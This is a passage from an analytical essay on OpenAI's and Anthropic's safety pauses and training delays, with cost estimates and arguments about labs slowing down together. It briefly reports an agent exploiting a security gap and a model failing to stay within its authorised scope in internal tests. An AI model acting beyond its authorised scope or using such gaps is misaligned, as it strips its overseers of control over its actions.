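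A lab can use a safety case to decide what to repair. OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system again to look for others. It has since built a control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. But a safety case covers only the dangers its writers thought of. This gap was discovered because an agent happened to use it for something harmless.

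OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements slow releases.

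This decision followed a test result, and there was no known accident involving the model. OpenAI hasn't said how much the delay cost. If the new model would have brought in $500 million a month more than the old one, each month of delay would have cost that much in revenue. But the actual loss may have been smaller, because businesses would also have disliked an agent that exceeded its instructions. The delay may therefore have helped revenue as well as safety, which makes it weaker evidence of concern for strangers than the September pause.

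### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that Anthropic had raised the standards it must meet before training, and wanted to protect the model better against theft and make its alignment more reliable. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Mathur reports that Amodei ruled out any incident, or credible concern about one, as the cause of the delay.

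Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of another while testing continued, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Amodei said he would extend the training delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. He did not say what score or which repairs would count as satisfactory.

Anthropic therefore acted on its leaders' judgment, which is the hardest signal for outsiders to check. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Its author nevertheless believes the delay is real, because Anthropic's October prospectus, where a false statement could lead to a lawsuit, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could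 slow its progress relative to competitors.

Anthropic has not published the cost of the delay. Suppose the next model would add $1 billion a month to revenue, a fifth of it profit. A six-week delay would cost about $300 million, and at a shadow price of one dollar it would be worthwhile if it averted at least $300 million of harm to others. The delay also protects the company's own technology, so it could be worthwhile even if it averted less. Investors did not seem alarmed. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

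Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. TechTrenches reports that in October he gave the example of the Mythos model, saying that Anthropic had held it back from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices, but says that at other times it doesn't.

After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable, so that staff can examine it first. Staff may still use it during the wait for work on safety, alignment and security.

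The wait probably slows research only a little. If the new model makes researchers 10% faster, a 14-day wait sets them back by about 1.3 days, because they can still use the old one. If it doubled their speed, they would lose a week. thezvi finds in the prospectus that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to speed up AI research, so the wait slows work the company values highly, and the setback will grow as the models improve.

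Amodei calls the wait an experiment. Its main weakness is the exemption for safety work, since a single study of training methods can make a model both safer and more capable. He suggests that an embedded evaluator could judge doubtful cases, but TechTrenches notes that he does not promise that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of how staff used the model. Amodei also writes in the same essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

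### Whether labs will slow down only together

Many people in the industry think a lab can't slow down much by itself, because its rivals would carry on. Fudan University summarises a report proposing a pause that would take effect only if well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions and could verify that the others had stopped.

Amodei took a similar position in September. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that the only step Anthropic committed to on its own was letting in outside evaluators, which allows others to watch the company but doesn't slow it down. Shared limits on the pace of progress would need an exemption from antitrust law. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei thought companies should start setting common standards voluntarily,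 because laws take time.

Even a lab that fully counted harm to outsiders might reason this way. If one of five labs stops for a month while the rest continue, it loses $3 billion and averts $2 billion of expected harm. If all five stop, each loses only $1 billion, because none of them falls behind, and together they avert $10 billion. At a shadow price of one dollar, the lab should refuse to stop alone but agree to stop with the others. Refusing to slow down alone therefore doesn't prove that a lab is indifferent to the harm. It is also a convenient excuse, since a lab that promises to stop only when every rival does may never have to stop.

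Events between August and December fit a weaker version of the view. OpenAI paused twice and Anthropic delayed its next model without any agreement between them. All three interruptions lasted days or weeks and mostly improved security and containment, which reduce the danger from a lab's own models whatever its rivals do. No lab unilaterally gave up several months of progress to slow the whole field.

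There is little sign that one lab's pause made the other stop. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that Anthropic saw no need to follow OpenAI's August pause, though it disclosed at the end of that month that it had suspended some riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic says it had its own reasons for its November delay.

Amodei hopes that good practices will spread through competition for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says that those companies then take more interest in the practice. thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job. The approach may work for practices that are easy to copy, such as publishing risk reports, but a rival is unlikely to delay a model because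 of a recruit's praise.

Amodei wants a law for larger slowdowns. He proposes that every frontier lab should initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop more capable ones. If the new model made researchers 10% faster, each lab would lose five to eight days of progress per model, but none would fall behind a competitor that obeyed the same law. A US law would not bind labs in China, but Amodei believes American companies are far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.
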